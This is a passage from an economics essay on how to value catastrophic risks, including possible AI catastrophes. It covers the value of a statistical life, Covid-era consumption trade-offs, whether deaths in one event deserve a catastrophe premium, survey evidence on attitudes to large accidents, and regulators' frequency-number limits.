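The gap is unsurprising. In an online appendix, Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2021) trace the gunpoint value to 1970s work on the "ransom" a person would pay for something irreplaceable. They also cite a result by Eeckhoudt and Hammitt that a person's ransom for her own life equals her wealth if that wealth does her no good after death. The gunpoint value therefore reflects people's wealth much more than their desire to live, so $251,000 is not what a life is "really" worth. Hugonnier and colleagues recommend the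 VSL for small risk reductions spread over large populations, and would reserve the gunpoint value for cases such as terminal care, where one known person faces death.

### Covid-19 and curved utility

Covid-19 gave economists a reason to do this calculation for a whole society. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, asked what share of one year's consumption everyone should be willing to give up to avoid the deaths. They started with simple multiplication:

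α = δ × v × LE

Here α is the share of a year's consumption, δ is the extra death rate, v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, and LE is the number of years the victims would otherwise have lived. Hall and colleagues set v at 6, based on the EPA's VSL, and LE at 14.5 years. A death rate of 0.44%, taken from early testing in Indiana, gives an α of about 38%. The 0.81% implied by Imperial College London's projections gives about 70%.

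These answers assume that giving up the last dollar of a 70% cut hurts no more than giving up the first. Hall and colleagues corrected this with a curved utility function, in which each further cut hurts more than the one before. The parameter γ sets how curved the function is. They chose γ = 2, which makes the corrected share α ÷ (1 + α).

| Extra death rate | Simple multiplication | With curved utility |
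|---|---|---|
| 0.44% | 38.4% of a year's consumption | 27.7% |
| 0.81% | 70.5% | 41.3% |
| 2% (same formula, illustrative) | 174% | 64% |

Jones later described the 28% as a share of GDP, but the original calculation uses consumption, which is smaller. American consumption is $14.7 trillion a year, so 28% of it is about $4.1 trillion, compared with $5.6 trillion from simple multiplication.

The correction depends on γ, which Hall and colleagues assumed rather than measured. Martin and Pindyck say that economists in finance and macroeconomics usually put it between 2 and 5. If γ were 3, the 28% would fall to about 25%. The correction also assumes that the whole sacrifice is made in one year. Hall and colleagues note that a society could cut investment as well as consumption, spreading the sacrifice over time, which would probably put the answer between the two columns.

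### How large is too large?

Simple multiplication overstated the payment by more than a third, even though a death rate of 0.44% is a small risk for each person. This is because a payment of 38% of a year's consumption is a large change to anyone's budget, however small the risk it removes.

The next table applies the same curve to the woman with a VSL of $10 million. In one column, she has to pay out of a single year's consumption of $56,000. In the other, she can draw on 40 years of consumption, or $2.24 million, ignoring discounting.

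| Risk of death removed | Fixed price | Paid out of one year | Spread over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $980 | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $8,500 | $10,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $36,000 | $96,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $53,000 | $690,000 |
| 50% | $5 million | $55,000 | $1.5 million |

For someone who can spread the cost, the fixed price is nearly right up to a risk of about 1%. At 10% it is too high by almost half, and at 50% it is more than three times too high. For someone who must pay at once, it is badly wrong at risks well below 1%. Spending to prevent an AI catastrophe looks more like the right-hand column, because governments can borrow and spread the cost over many years. An emergency shutdown after a pathogen has escaped looks more like the middle column.

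### Each person's chance of dying

An event that kills everyone sounds like the last thing to which a marginal value could apply. But the formula for the VSL contains only one person's probability of death. It has no term for how many others die with her. Suppose that three policies each remove one of these hazards to 340 million Americans, with a VSL of $10 million:

| Hazard removed | Deaths if it happens | Cut in each person's risk | Expected deaths avoided | Total value |
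|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pollutant certain to kill 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 | 0.01 percentage points | 34,000 | $340 billion |
| A 1% chance of a pandemic that kills 1 in 100 | 3.4 million | 0.01 percentage points | 34,000 | $340 billion |
| A 0.01% chance of an event that kills everyone | 340 million | 0.01 percentage points | 34,000 | $340 billion |

Each person gets the same extra safety from all three policies, so if she cares only about her own survival, she should pay the same $1,000 for each. Economists observe payments of about that size in wage studies. An analyst can therefore use the VSL for the third hazard about as confidently as for the first, even though it would be absurd to ask what Americans would pay to avoid certain extinction. Martin and Pindyck defend their use of the VSL in the same way, arguing that even a severe pandemic gives each individual only a small probability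 of death.

This reasoning concerns what people would pay for their own lives and leaves open whether society has further reasons to dread many deaths at once. It also assumes that everyone faces a similar risk. If a catastrophe would fall mainly on one region, the national average risk may be 0.1% while that region's residents face 10%, and the fixed price will be wrong for them.

### When the change is no longer small

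Some AI researchers think the risk is far higher than the levels in the last table. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. If the risk is that high, whether the VSL still works depends mostly on how much of it a policy removes.

A policy that lowers a 10% risk to 9.9% still makes only a small change to each person's risk. The fixed price values that change at $10,000 per person, and the dead-anyway effect could raise this by at most about 11%. For a policy that removes the entire 10% risk, the fixed price gives $1 million per person, while the more realistic figure in the earlier table is $690,000. Even the lower figure is around eight years of GDP per person, so the error from using the fixed price is unlikely to change the verdict on a cheap policy, though it could easily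 do so for a very expensive one.

Analysts can also make the mistake by valuing a large reduction in risk one small part at a time. Suppose ten policies each remove one percentage point of risk. Valued separately, each is worth about $96,000 to the woman in the example, or $960,000 in total, but she would pay only $690,000 for all ten together because paying for the early ones would leave her poorer. Martin and Pindyck prove that, similarly, people would pay less to avert two different catastrophes than the sum of what they would pay to avert each alone. An agency that assesses one threat at a time can therefore approve more spending than the public would want.

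All these corrections assume that the people in danger are the ones who pay. If a company wants to expose them to a new risk, one could instead ask how much compensation they would accept, and Pratt and Zeckhauser point out that this reverses the wealth effect. With the same utility curve, 40 years of consumption, and money that is worthless after death, the woman would want about $106,000 to accept a 1% risk, only slightly more than she would pay to remove it. For a 10% risk she would want $2.2 million, more than three times what she would pay. No amount would be enough for a risk above about 18%.

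## Should deaths in one event count for more than the same deaths apart?

The VSL puts the same value on removing a 0.01% chance that every American dies as on removing a pollutant that is certain to kill 34,000 of them. Many people think removing the risk to everyone is worth more, and some would add a catastrophe premium, an extra weight on each death because many people die in the same event.

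### Averse, neutral or accepting

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, compare risks with the same expected deaths. They call one risk more catastrophic than another if its deaths are more bunched together, which makes both very low and very high death tolls more likely. Statisticians call this a mean-preserving spread, because the possible death tolls are more spread out but their average is the same.

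Rheinberger and Treich illustrate the idea with the US President and Vice President, who have to attend the same ceremony. Suppose any plane they take has a 1% chance of crashing.

| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plane | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Separate planes | 98.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% | 0.02 |

Putting two people on separate planes instead of the same one makes it a hundred times less likely that both die, but nearly doubles the chance that at least one does. Someone who prefers separate planes is catastrophe averse, someone who prefers the same plane is catastrophe accepting, and someone who has no preference is catastrophe neutral.

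This definition can't rank every pair of risks. For example, one hazard might have a 50% chance of killing 400 people and otherwise kill no one, while another kills 190 people for certain and has a 1% chance of killing another 1,000. Both have 200 expected deaths, but neither is a spread of the other, because the first has the lower minimum (0 deaths against 190) and the second has the higher maximum (1,190 against 400). To choose between them, an analyst needs to specify how much worse a large event is.

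### Putting a number on the premium

The usual method is to raise the number of deaths, d, to a power α. (Hall and colleagues used the same letter for a share of consumption, which is unrelated.)

**weighted deaths = probability × d^α, summed over all outcomes**

If α is 1, this equals the expected number of deaths. If α is above 1, deaths in large events count for more, and if it is below 1, they count for less.

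In 2007, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein devised three problems that show how much depends on α. Each involves 200 expected deaths, all of which the government can prevent at a given cost.

| Problem | α = 1 | α = 1.2 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths | 200 | 9,100 | 4 |
| Even chance of 400 deaths | 200 | 660 | 60 |
| 200 certain deaths | 200 | 580 | 69 |

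The one-in-a-million risk counts about 16 times as much as the 200 certain deaths if α is 1.2, and about a sixteenth as much if α is 0.8. Sunstein would give the risk priority because he thinks losing 200 million people, about two thirds of the US population, is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. He also worries that in practice it would get the lowest priority, because people tend to neglect unlikely disasters.

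To put the premium into a cost-benefit analysis, one can multiply the weighted deaths by the VSL, as Bohnenblust and Slovic proposed in 1998. The formula for the benefit of a policy becomes:

B = Δp × (N^α × V + Y) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Each death then counts as N^(α − 1) deaths. The next table applies this weight to the earlier example, in which an event would kill 200,000 people and cost $1 trillion in output, and a policy makes the event half a percentage point less likely.

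| α | Each death counts as | Price of the event | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $3.0 trillion | $11 billion |
| 1.05 | 1.8 | $4.7 trillion | $17 billion |
| 1.1 | 3.4 | $7.8 trillion | $29 billion |
| 1.2 | 11.5 | $24 trillion | $89 billion |

An exponent α of only 1.2 makes the policy worth eight times as much. The theory gives no basis for choosing between an α of 1.05 and one of 1.2, so an advocate could justify almost any budget by choosing α to suit.

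The premium also depends on what counts as one event. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, asks whether 100 deaths in a plane crash are any more of a disaster than 100 deaths in separate cars, or from asbestos. Rheinberger and Treich's definition doesn't settle this, because it requires no common cause, time or place. At an α of 1.2, an analyst who treats a pandemic as 100 regional outbreaks that each kill 2,000 people counts each death as 4.6 deaths. If she treats it as one event, she counts each as 11.5. An analyst who values every death equally gets the same total either way.

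### The conflict with fairness

Giving extra weight to deaths that occur in one event can conflict with the wish to share risks fairly. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that anyone who ranks risks by the number of deaths and prefers to balance risks evenly between people must be catastrophe accepting. This means that, when expected deaths are equal, they prefer a smaller chance of many deaths to a larger chance of few.

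An example with two people shows the reason. Suppose a hazard is certain to kill one of them, and everyone knows which. A regulator can instead expose each of them to an independent 50% risk. This is fairer, and one person still dies on average, but there is a 25% chance that both die, a 50% chance that one does and a 25% chance that neither does. At an α of 1.2, two deaths together count as 2.3 separate deaths, so the weighted total rises from 1 to 1.07. A regulator who applied the premium would therefore leave one person to certain death. To prefer the fairer option, the regulator has to count two deaths together as less than twice as bad as one.

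Linnerooth-Buyer gives an example with 1,000 people. If two of them each face a 50% risk of death and the others face none, expected deaths are one and at most two people can die. If all 1,000 face an independent risk of 1 in 1,000, expected deaths are still one, but there is a tiny chance that everyone dies.

She thinks that Keeney's proof relies on too narrow a view of what people care about. The proof uses expected utility theory, in which only outcomes have value, so how the odds arise makes no difference. But people may dislike a single draw that decides everyone's fate, and prefer a risk over which each person has some control. They can have this preference without thinking a life is worth more when other people die too.

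The proof also assumes that people's deaths are statistically independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, argue that this limits the proof's relevance. If the regulator tosses a coin to decide which of the two people dies, each has an equal chance and exactly one death is certain, so the conflict disappears. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguish a fair process from a fair result. The coin toss provides only a fair process, because one person still dies and the other lives.

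The coin example offers little help with AI catastrophes, because an engineered pathogen or a failing power grid raises many people's risk at once, and nobody can arrange for a pandemic to kill exactly one person in every pair. According to Rheinberger and Treich, the conflict remains whenever shifting risk from more exposed to less exposed people doesn't make their risks less correlated. This is probably the usual case.

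### Sharing a fate

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling described a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft. One is defective, but nobody knows which. If each takes a different one, exactly one of them will die and three will grieve. If they fly together, they have a 75% chance of all living and a 25% chance of all dying. Each person's risk of death is 25% either way. Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to fly together, because that nearly eliminates the risk of bereavement.

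So the family should take its risks together, while the President and Vice President should take theirs separately, because the deaths affect the survivors differently. If both leaders die at once, the country loses the replacement along with the person he was meant to replace, whereas the family suffers most when only some of its members die. The number of deaths doesn't explain either choice, which is a problem for any premium based only on that number.

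Economists have studied the same question with social welfare functions, rules that rank outcomes for a whole society from how well each person fares. Rheinberger and Treich test several of them on three coin tosses, adapted from an example by Peter Diamond:

- **A:** both people live on heads, and both die on tails.
- **B:** Ann alone lives on heads, and Ben alone lives on tails.
- **C:** Ann lives and Ben dies, whichever way the coin lands.

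All three have one expected death, but only in A could both people die. C is also unfair before the toss, since Ben has no chance of surviving.

| Social welfare function | Ranking | Attitude to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (adds up expected utility) | A = B = C | Neutral |
| Ex ante prioritarian (favours people with poor prospects) | A = B, both better than C | Neutral |
| Ex post prioritarian (favours people who end up badly off) | A = B = C | Neutral |
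| Fleurbaey's (dislikes unequal results) | A better than B = C | Accepting |
| Bommier and Zuber's, with a positive aversion parameter | B = C, both better than A | Averse |

The more common functions, like standard cost-benefit analysis, count deaths the same whether they happen together or apart. Fleurbaey's function ranks A higher because the two people always share the same fate, as in Schelling's family. Only Bommier and Zuber's function with a positive parameter supports a premium for deaths in one event, and a negative parameter would make those deaths count for less.

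A premium also has the awkward consequence that the value of saving a person depends on how many other people in the same event the policy can't save. At an α of 1.2, saving one person from an event that kills 200,000 counts about four times as much as saving one from an event that kills 200. A rescue service that followed this rule would save one person from the larger event rather than three from the smaller one.

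Another is that a premium can favour a policy that makes everyone less safe. Suppose the US government must accept either a 0.01% chance of an event that kills all 340 million Americans or a pollutant that is certain to kill 136,000 of them at random. Every American is four times as likely to die from the pollutant as from the event. But at an α of 1.2, the pollutant causes 1.4 million weighted deaths and the event causes an expected 1.7 million, so the government would choose the pollutant. Economists call this a violation of the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option, society should choose it.

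This objection is strong if Americans care only about their own survival. But many also want their country, or humanity, to continue, and they might knowingly accept the higher personal risk. The premium would then match their preferences, though only because they value something besides the number of deaths.

### Reasons for a premium

The simplest argument against a premium is that it leads agencies to save fewer lives. Suppose an agency can fund either a road-safety programme that would save 1,000 people or a biosecurity programme that would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of an event that kills 200,000. The biosecurity programme would save 200 expected lives, but at an α of 1.2 it scores about 2,300 weighted deaths avoided. If the road deaths would have happened one at a time, the road programme scores only 1,000, so the agency picks biosecurity and gives up 800 expected lives. Lichtenstein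 and colleagues, whom Linnerooth-Buyer quotes, think that officials have a moral duty to save as many lives as possible, which implies neutrality.

Supporters of a premium can reply that a large event does more harm per death than a small one. This is often true, but an analyst can usually value the extra harm directly. If she also adds a premium, she counts that harm twice.

Adding a premium for deaths that occur in one event can count the same harm twice, and overwhelmed hospitals are the clearest case. Suppose a pandemic kills 200,000 people by infection, and another 50,000 die of heart attacks, strokes and difficult births because the hospitals are full. Valuing all 250,000 deaths at $10 million each gives $2.5 trillion. Counting only the infected and adding a 25% premium for the strain on hospitals gives the same total. But counting all 250,000 and adding the premium gives $3.125 trillion,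 of which $625 billion is double counting.

The same goes for the collapse of institutions. Rheinberger and Treich doubt that the courts would be operating after a large asteroid collision. Without courts, banks or police, production would fall for years and more people would die of hunger and violence. The lost production belongs in Y and the later deaths in N. The number of deaths is a poor guide to whether institutions survive. A cyberattack that killed 500 people could stop the payment system, while a heatwave that killed 50,000 pensioners might leave every institution working.

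A catastrophe can also destroy a whole community. If a pathogen killed all 40,000 people on an island with its own language, the world would lose that community as well as the people, which would not happen if it killed 40,000 people in scattered places. Emigrants from the island, and even strangers, might pay to prevent that loss. Economists would find it hard to measure, and d^α leaves it out. It gives both cases the same weight because it depends only on how many people die, not on who they are.

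Bereavement is a reason against a premium for deaths in the very largest events. Linnerooth-Buyer notes that Zeckhauser reasoned in 1976 that catastrophes might reduce total willingness to pay, since there is less suffering when whole families and communities die together. The argument holds for grief, since nobody is left to grieve if everyone dies. Economists sometimes adjust their estimates for bereavement and social disruption, which they can do without assuming that grief per death rises with the size of the event.

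Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, reject d^α and every other formula based only on the number of deaths. One of their reasons is that accidents are signals of future trouble. If an AI model helped someone make a pathogen that killed only three people, the main news would be that the model could help someone do it again. The analyst should then raise her estimate of the probability of another attack, but she shouldn't count the three deaths as worse.

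### Posterity and other harms without a price

The loss of future generations is the best reason for valuing the largest catastrophes at more than N × V. An event that kills everyone also prevents anyone from being born later. The VSL includes the value of those future lives only to the extent that people now alive would pay for humanity to continue.

It makes more sense to count this loss in a separate term than with a power of d. Suppose one event kills all 8 billion people and another kills 99% of them. The 80 million survivors of the second event might rebuild, and humanity might last for many thousands of years. Yet with an α of 1.2, extinction comes out only 1.2% worse. The separate term would be the value of the lost future multiplied by the chance that the survivors never recover. It would be zero for a pandemic that killed 200,000 people and could be enormous for extinction.

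The value of the future births that extinction would prevent depends mostly on ethics and the discount rate. About 130 million people are born each year. If an analyst valued each prevented birth at $10 million, the same as a death, the loss would be $1.3 quadrillion a year. Discounted at 3%, all future births would come to $43 quadrillion, roughly half the $80 quadrillion for the people now alive. At 1% they would come to $130 quadrillion, and without discounting the total would keep growing for as long as humanity would have lasted. But many philosophers deny that anyone suffers a loss by never being born, and on that view the value is zero apart from what living people would pay for humanity to continue.

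Richard Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe* shows why it helps to keep the value per death separate from any premium for catastrophe. Posner valued preventing human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, multiplying 12 billion people by a VSL of $28 million. According to Rheinberger and Treich, he kept the VSL that high to reflect the horror of extinction. At $10 million per death, the total would be $120 quadrillion, so nearly two thirds of his figure would be a premium. A reader who rejects the premium has to work this out herself. Rheinberger and Treich add that others think even Posner's total is far too small.

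A premium can also stand in for harms the analyst has missed. Nobody has seen modern institutions lose a tenth of their staff in a month, and the missed harms are probably larger per death in a large event than in a small one. If so, a premium of zero is too low. But the analyst should describe the premium as an allowance for missing items and reduce it whenever she adds one of them to the total.

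The last reason is that people might mind bunched deaths more, even once every consequence is counted. Cost-benefit analysis would then have to include the premium, because it measures value by people's preferences. Linnerooth-Buyer shows that its neutrality between bunched and separate deaths assumes that people at risk care only about their chance of survival and that nobody else would pay to protect them. Either assumption could be false. But people could also prefer bunched deaths, as Schelling's family does, and the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich review contain more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Following public preferences could therefore mean counting bunched deaths for less than separate ones.

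## What people prefer and what safety regulators do about large accidents

Since about 1980, researchers have tested people's attitudes to many deaths in a single accident, mostly by asking volunteers to choose between safety policies for other people. Most of the volunteers were "catastrophe accepting", meaning that they preferred a small chance of many deaths to a larger chance of a few when the expected number of deaths was the same.

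Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from 16 publications. The table sorts them by the largest death toll that respondents had to consider.

| Largest death toll considered | Acceptance | Aversion | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| More than 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All results | 13 | 3 | 3 |

A count like this gives a study of 22 officials the same weight as a study of several hundred households. The newest result dates from 2012, so none of the researchers could have asked about Covid-19 or today's AI systems. Only one of the 19 results concerns anything near the size of a global catastrophe, and it comes from Sunstein's problems, which involve up to 200 million deaths.

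### Certain deaths or a gamble

The most famous of these questions comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). A disease is expected to kill 600 Americans, and respondents must choose between two programmes. Under the first, 400 people will die. The second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Both have 400 expected deaths, but 78% of respondents chose the second.

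Tversky and Kahneman then described the same programmes by the lives they would save. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600. This time 72% chose the certain option, so the change in wording alone moved the majority from accepting the risk to avoiding it.

In 2001 the political scientist James Druckman tried to remove the effect by stating both the number of deaths and the number of survivors. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 43% of his respondents then chose the certain option, so a small majority chose the gamble. The certain option got 68% when he mentioned only lives saved and 23% when he mentioned only deaths. A pollster who asked about an AI safety law could probably produce a premium by describing the people it would save, or a discount by describing the people who would still die.

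Baruch Fischhoff thought that the natural way to describe such problems was in terms of deaths. In 1983 he varied the number of deaths, from 100 to 100,000, and their probability. At least 70% of his respondents chose the gamble in every version. This is the best evidence that people still accept the gamble at larger death tolls, but it comes only from the wording that makes them more likely to accept it.

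People's answers also depend on which disasters they have in mind. In 2009 Olivola and Sagara showed respondents different sets of past death tolls before asking about the disease, and the answers changed depending on which set respondents saw. There is no record of death tolls from AI catastrophes, so respondents would have to draw on other examples, such as pandemics, industrial accidents or films.

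### Fairness again

Some of the evidence for acceptance is really evidence about fairness. In 1988 Keller and Sarin described an island where 100 people might catch a fatal disease and there was too little serum to protect them all fully. The health officer could give everyone a low dose, leaving each person with a 10% risk of death, or give the serum only to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. Expected deaths were 10 either way, but 52 of the 53 respondents chose equal doses.

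Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance because the death toll varies more with equal doses. But the standard deviation is only slightly higher, at 3.00 compared with 2.96 for unequal doses, so someone who saw only the death tolls could hardly tell the two policies apart. The respondents were almost certainly reacting to how the southerners were treated. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and the answers matched the choices almost perfectly.

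Researchers have also asked people whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person to save 99 others, or let all 100 face an independent 1% risk of death. One person dies on average in both cases, but sharing the risk creates a 26% chance that two or more die. In 1982 Hammerton and colleagues found that 100 of 118 respondents approved of the sacrifice. Keller and Sarin repeated the question, and 42 of their 53 respondents preferred to share the risk. Neither study is strong evidence, because the samples are small and the results are far apart.

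### Many small accidents or one large one

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have lowered expected deaths by 10%.

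In 1995 Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about accidents on the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% wanted to spend it on large accidents. Carlsson and colleagues found similar preferences about road safety among the Swedish public in 2012. Among Swedish public administrators, about 40% wanted to prevent large accidents, about 40% wanted to prevent small ones, and the rest had no preference.

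Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, gave lay people and hazard experts two sets of choices involving between 1 and 100 possible deaths. Neither group showed extra aversion to large accidents. One of his experiments, on road accidents, gave an estimate of 0.84 for α, the exponent on the number of deaths in the catastrophe premium. At that value, an accident that kills ten times as many people counts as only about seven times as bad.

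Rheinberger's respondents explained afterwards that they held the authorities responsible for a series of small accidents but put rare, large ones down to chance. This is reasonable enough for a coach that goes off a mountain road, but much less so for a pandemic that someone started with the help of an AI model, because the public could blame both the attacker and the developer. So acceptance of large road accidents may not carry over to AI.

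Evidence from the few officials who have taken part in such studies is also inconclusive. In 1991 Hubert and colleagues found strong catastrophe aversion among 22 senior French administrators. They were responsible for local safety, and a large accident could have ended their careers, so their answers may reflect their own interests more than the public's.

### A sixtyfold premium in Japan

The largest premium comes from a Japanese survey of what people would pay to avoid deaths from power generation. In *The Effect of Risk Characteristics on the Willingness to Pay*, Itaoka, Saito and colleagues (2006) surveyed 910 people in the Tokyo region and Gifu City and analysed the answers of 639. Each respondent chose six times among the current situation and two programmes that would raise household taxes and reduce deaths from nuclear disasters, fossil-fuel pollution or both.

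The survey put the chance of a nuclear disaster at 30 in a million each year and its death toll at 4,000, or 0.12 expected deaths a year. Fossil-fuel pollution killed 1,000 people a year. Households would pay about 500 yen to avoid one pollution death and more than 30,000 yen, about 60 times as much, to avoid one expected death from a nuclear disaster. At 4,000 deaths, a premium of that size corresponds to an α of about 1.5.

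But the premium disappeared in another version of the survey, in which Itaoka and colleagues removed the words "nuclear" and "fossil fuel" and gave each hazard 100 expected deaths a year. One hazard killed 100 people every year, and the other had a 0.5% yearly chance of killing 20,000. Respondents would pay 433 yen per routine death avoided and 291 yen per expected disaster death avoided, even though this disaster was five times as large as the nuclear one.

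The likely explanation is that respondents paid little attention to probability. The number of deaths in a disaster affected their choices, but the chance of the disaster had no statistically significant effect. Suppose a household would pay 1,800 yen to halve a disaster's death toll from 4,000 to 2,000, whatever the chance of the disaster. If that chance is 30 in a million, the payment avoids 0.06 expected deaths, or 30,000 yen per expected death avoided. If it is 0.5%, the payment avoids ten, or 180 yen each. The apparent value per death is more than 99% lower in the second case, even though the household's attitude to many people dying at once is the same.

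A survey on AI would probably have the same problem. If people would pay the same amount to halve the death toll of an AI catastrophe whether its chance was 1% or 0.001%, the researcher could change the value per death a thousandfold by choosing a different probability.

Rheinberger and Treich think the Japanese result is unsurprising because people dread nuclear accidents and have little control over them. The survey gives this explanation limited support, because when Itaoka and colleagues compared versions with and without labels, the word "nuclear" made no significant difference to what people would pay. The words "fossil fuel" lowered the amount by about 40%, perhaps because people had got used to that kind of pollution.

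A simpler question early in the survey is better evidence of aversion. Itaoka and colleagues asked whether respondents would rather avoid deaths from disasters or the same number of routine deaths. About half had no preference, and about two thirds of the others chose to avoid the disaster deaths. This shows a tendency towards aversion, but only among about a third of all respondents, and the question didn't measure how large a premium they would want.

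### Should policy follow these preferences?

Economists normally take people's preferences as given, but not their mistakes in arithmetic. The reasons for catastrophe acceptance seem to include both.

The wish to share risks fairly is a preference that a government could reasonably act on, but numbness to large numbers is harder to defend. In 1997 Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people were largely insensitive to how many lives a programme saved when many more were at risk. Rheinberger and Treich note that this could explain why an accident that kills 1,000 people seems less than ten times as bad as one that kills 100. If so, people are failing to imagine the extra 900 deaths, and a regulator who followed their judgment would neglect the largest dangers.

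Mistakes can also make people more averse to large accidents. In gambles over money, people usually give small probabilities too much weight, which would make a rare disaster seem more important than it is. The survey results tend to go against aversion, so Rheinberger and Treich think other psychological factors probably outweigh this one. Nobody has separated these effects well enough to say what a well-informed public would want.

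All these answers are hypothetical, because researchers cannot carry out respondents' choices about deaths. Experiments with money avoid that problem, but losing €40 is very different from dying. In 2014 Friedl and colleagues found that people would pay more to insure against losses that strike individuals independently than against losses that strike everyone together. This fits Schelling's point about sharing a fate, but it may only mean that people dislike being poorer than their neighbours.

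In 2008 Milinski and colleagues ran a game closer to catastrophe prevention. Six players each received €40 and could pay into a common fund over ten rounds without talking. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If not, there was a 90% chance that they would all lose everything. If everyone paid €2 a round, each player would be certain to keep €20, compared with an expected €4 if nobody paid. Only five of the ten groups reached the target.

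Half the groups failed even though the players plainly valued €20 more than €4, because each player could hope that the others would pay. Low spending on catastrophe prevention is therefore poor evidence that people value it little. According to Rheinberger and Treich, the temptation to let others pay grows as a risk becomes more catastrophic, because the risk threatens more people and each of them faces a smaller chance of harm.

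### Frequency and number of deaths

Many regulators give large accidents extra weight. Rheinberger notes that many official guidelines recommend this to reflect society's aversion to large accidents, although nobody had shown that lay people wanted it.

Regulators in several European countries use a frequency-number diagram, usually called an FN diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten. Engineers draw a curve for the plant, and the regulator draws a straight line for the highest frequency it will tolerate:

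**highest tolerable F(N) = k ÷ N^s**

Here k sets how strict the regulator is overall, and the line has a slope of −s. The next table uses two invented lines that both allow an accident with at least ten deaths once in 1,000 years.

| Deaths | Slope of −1 | Slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
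| 1,000 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 10 million years |
| 200,000 or more | Once in 20 million years | Once in 400 billion years |

A slope of −1 is catastrophe neutral. An accident ten times larger has to be ten times rarer, so the regulator treats it as ten times as bad. For a plant exactly on the line, accidents that kill 10 to 100 people cause as many expected deaths as accidents that kill 100 to 1,000.

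With a slope of −2, an accident ten times larger has to be a hundred times rarer. The regulator therefore treats it as a hundred times as bad, and each death in it as ten times as bad. The number s is equivalent to α, so any line steeper than −1 implies a catastrophe premium. A slope of −2 corresponds to an α of 2, far above the 1.2 that made the earlier policy worth eight times as much.

A steep line works for a chemical plant, where the worst accident might kill a few hundred people and engineers can estimate failure rates for valves and tanks, but not for an AI catastrophe. No developer could show that its model would kill 200,000 people less than once in 400 billion years. A regulator who applied this line literally would have to ban any model that might conceivably help cause such an event.

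### Problems with the line

In 1997 Evans and Verlander showed that a plant's result against an FN line depends only on its worst point relative to the line, however safe the plant is elsewhere. Two imaginary plants illustrate this for a line with a slope of −1. Plant A can have accidents that kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people, while Plant B can have only accidents that kill 1,000.

| | Highest tolerable frequency per million years | Plant A | Plant B |
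|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more deaths | 1,000 | 900 | 12 |
| 100 or more deaths | 100 | 90 | 12 |
| 1,000 or more deaths | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Expected deaths per million years | | 25,200 | 12,000 |
| Verdict | | Tolerable | Intolerable |

The regulator would approve Plant A and reject Plant B, even though Plant A kills twice as many people on average. This can happen even when the slope is supposed to be neutral.

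The result also depends on what the regulator counts as one plant. If ten sites each sit exactly on the line, their combined risk is ten times what the line allows. A company could even get an intolerable site classed as tolerable by splitting it into several smaller legal units. An AI regulator would have to decide whether to apply a limit to each model, each developer or the whole industry, because a limit that looks strict for one model might be very lax for all of them together.

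Some risk analysts have proposed a different rule, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation of deaths to expected deaths and compares the total with a fixed limit. A 10% yearly chance of one death and a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths both give 0.1 expected deaths a year. With a multiple of 3, the first hazard, whose standard deviation is 0.3, scores 1.0, and the second, whose standard deviation is 10, scores about 30. The multiple has no more basis in theory than α does, and for rare events the score is almost proportional to it.

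Regulators who use such limits usually first discard every option that leaves the risk intolerable, however cheap it is or however many lives it saves, and then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. Rheinberger and Treich object that the limits have no good theoretical foundation, which is a serious weakness in a test that can rule out an option before its costs and benefits are compared.

### Other official approaches

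Some regulators also limit the risk to each individual. For example, a regulator might require that no neighbour of a plant face more than a 1-in-a-million yearly risk of dying in an accident there. This protects the people who live closest to the plant, but the limit doesn't depend on how many neighbours there are, so a plant beside a city could pass the same test as a plant beside a village.

Regulators may also require firms to make the remaining risk "as low as reasonably practicable". How much this costs depends on what counts as reasonable. Suppose a safety measure would prevent one expected death, which the regulator values at $10 million. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the firm could refuse the measure if it cost more than $10 million. If the regulator let the firm refuse only when the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and defined that as more than ten times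 the benefit, the firm would have to spend up to $100 million.

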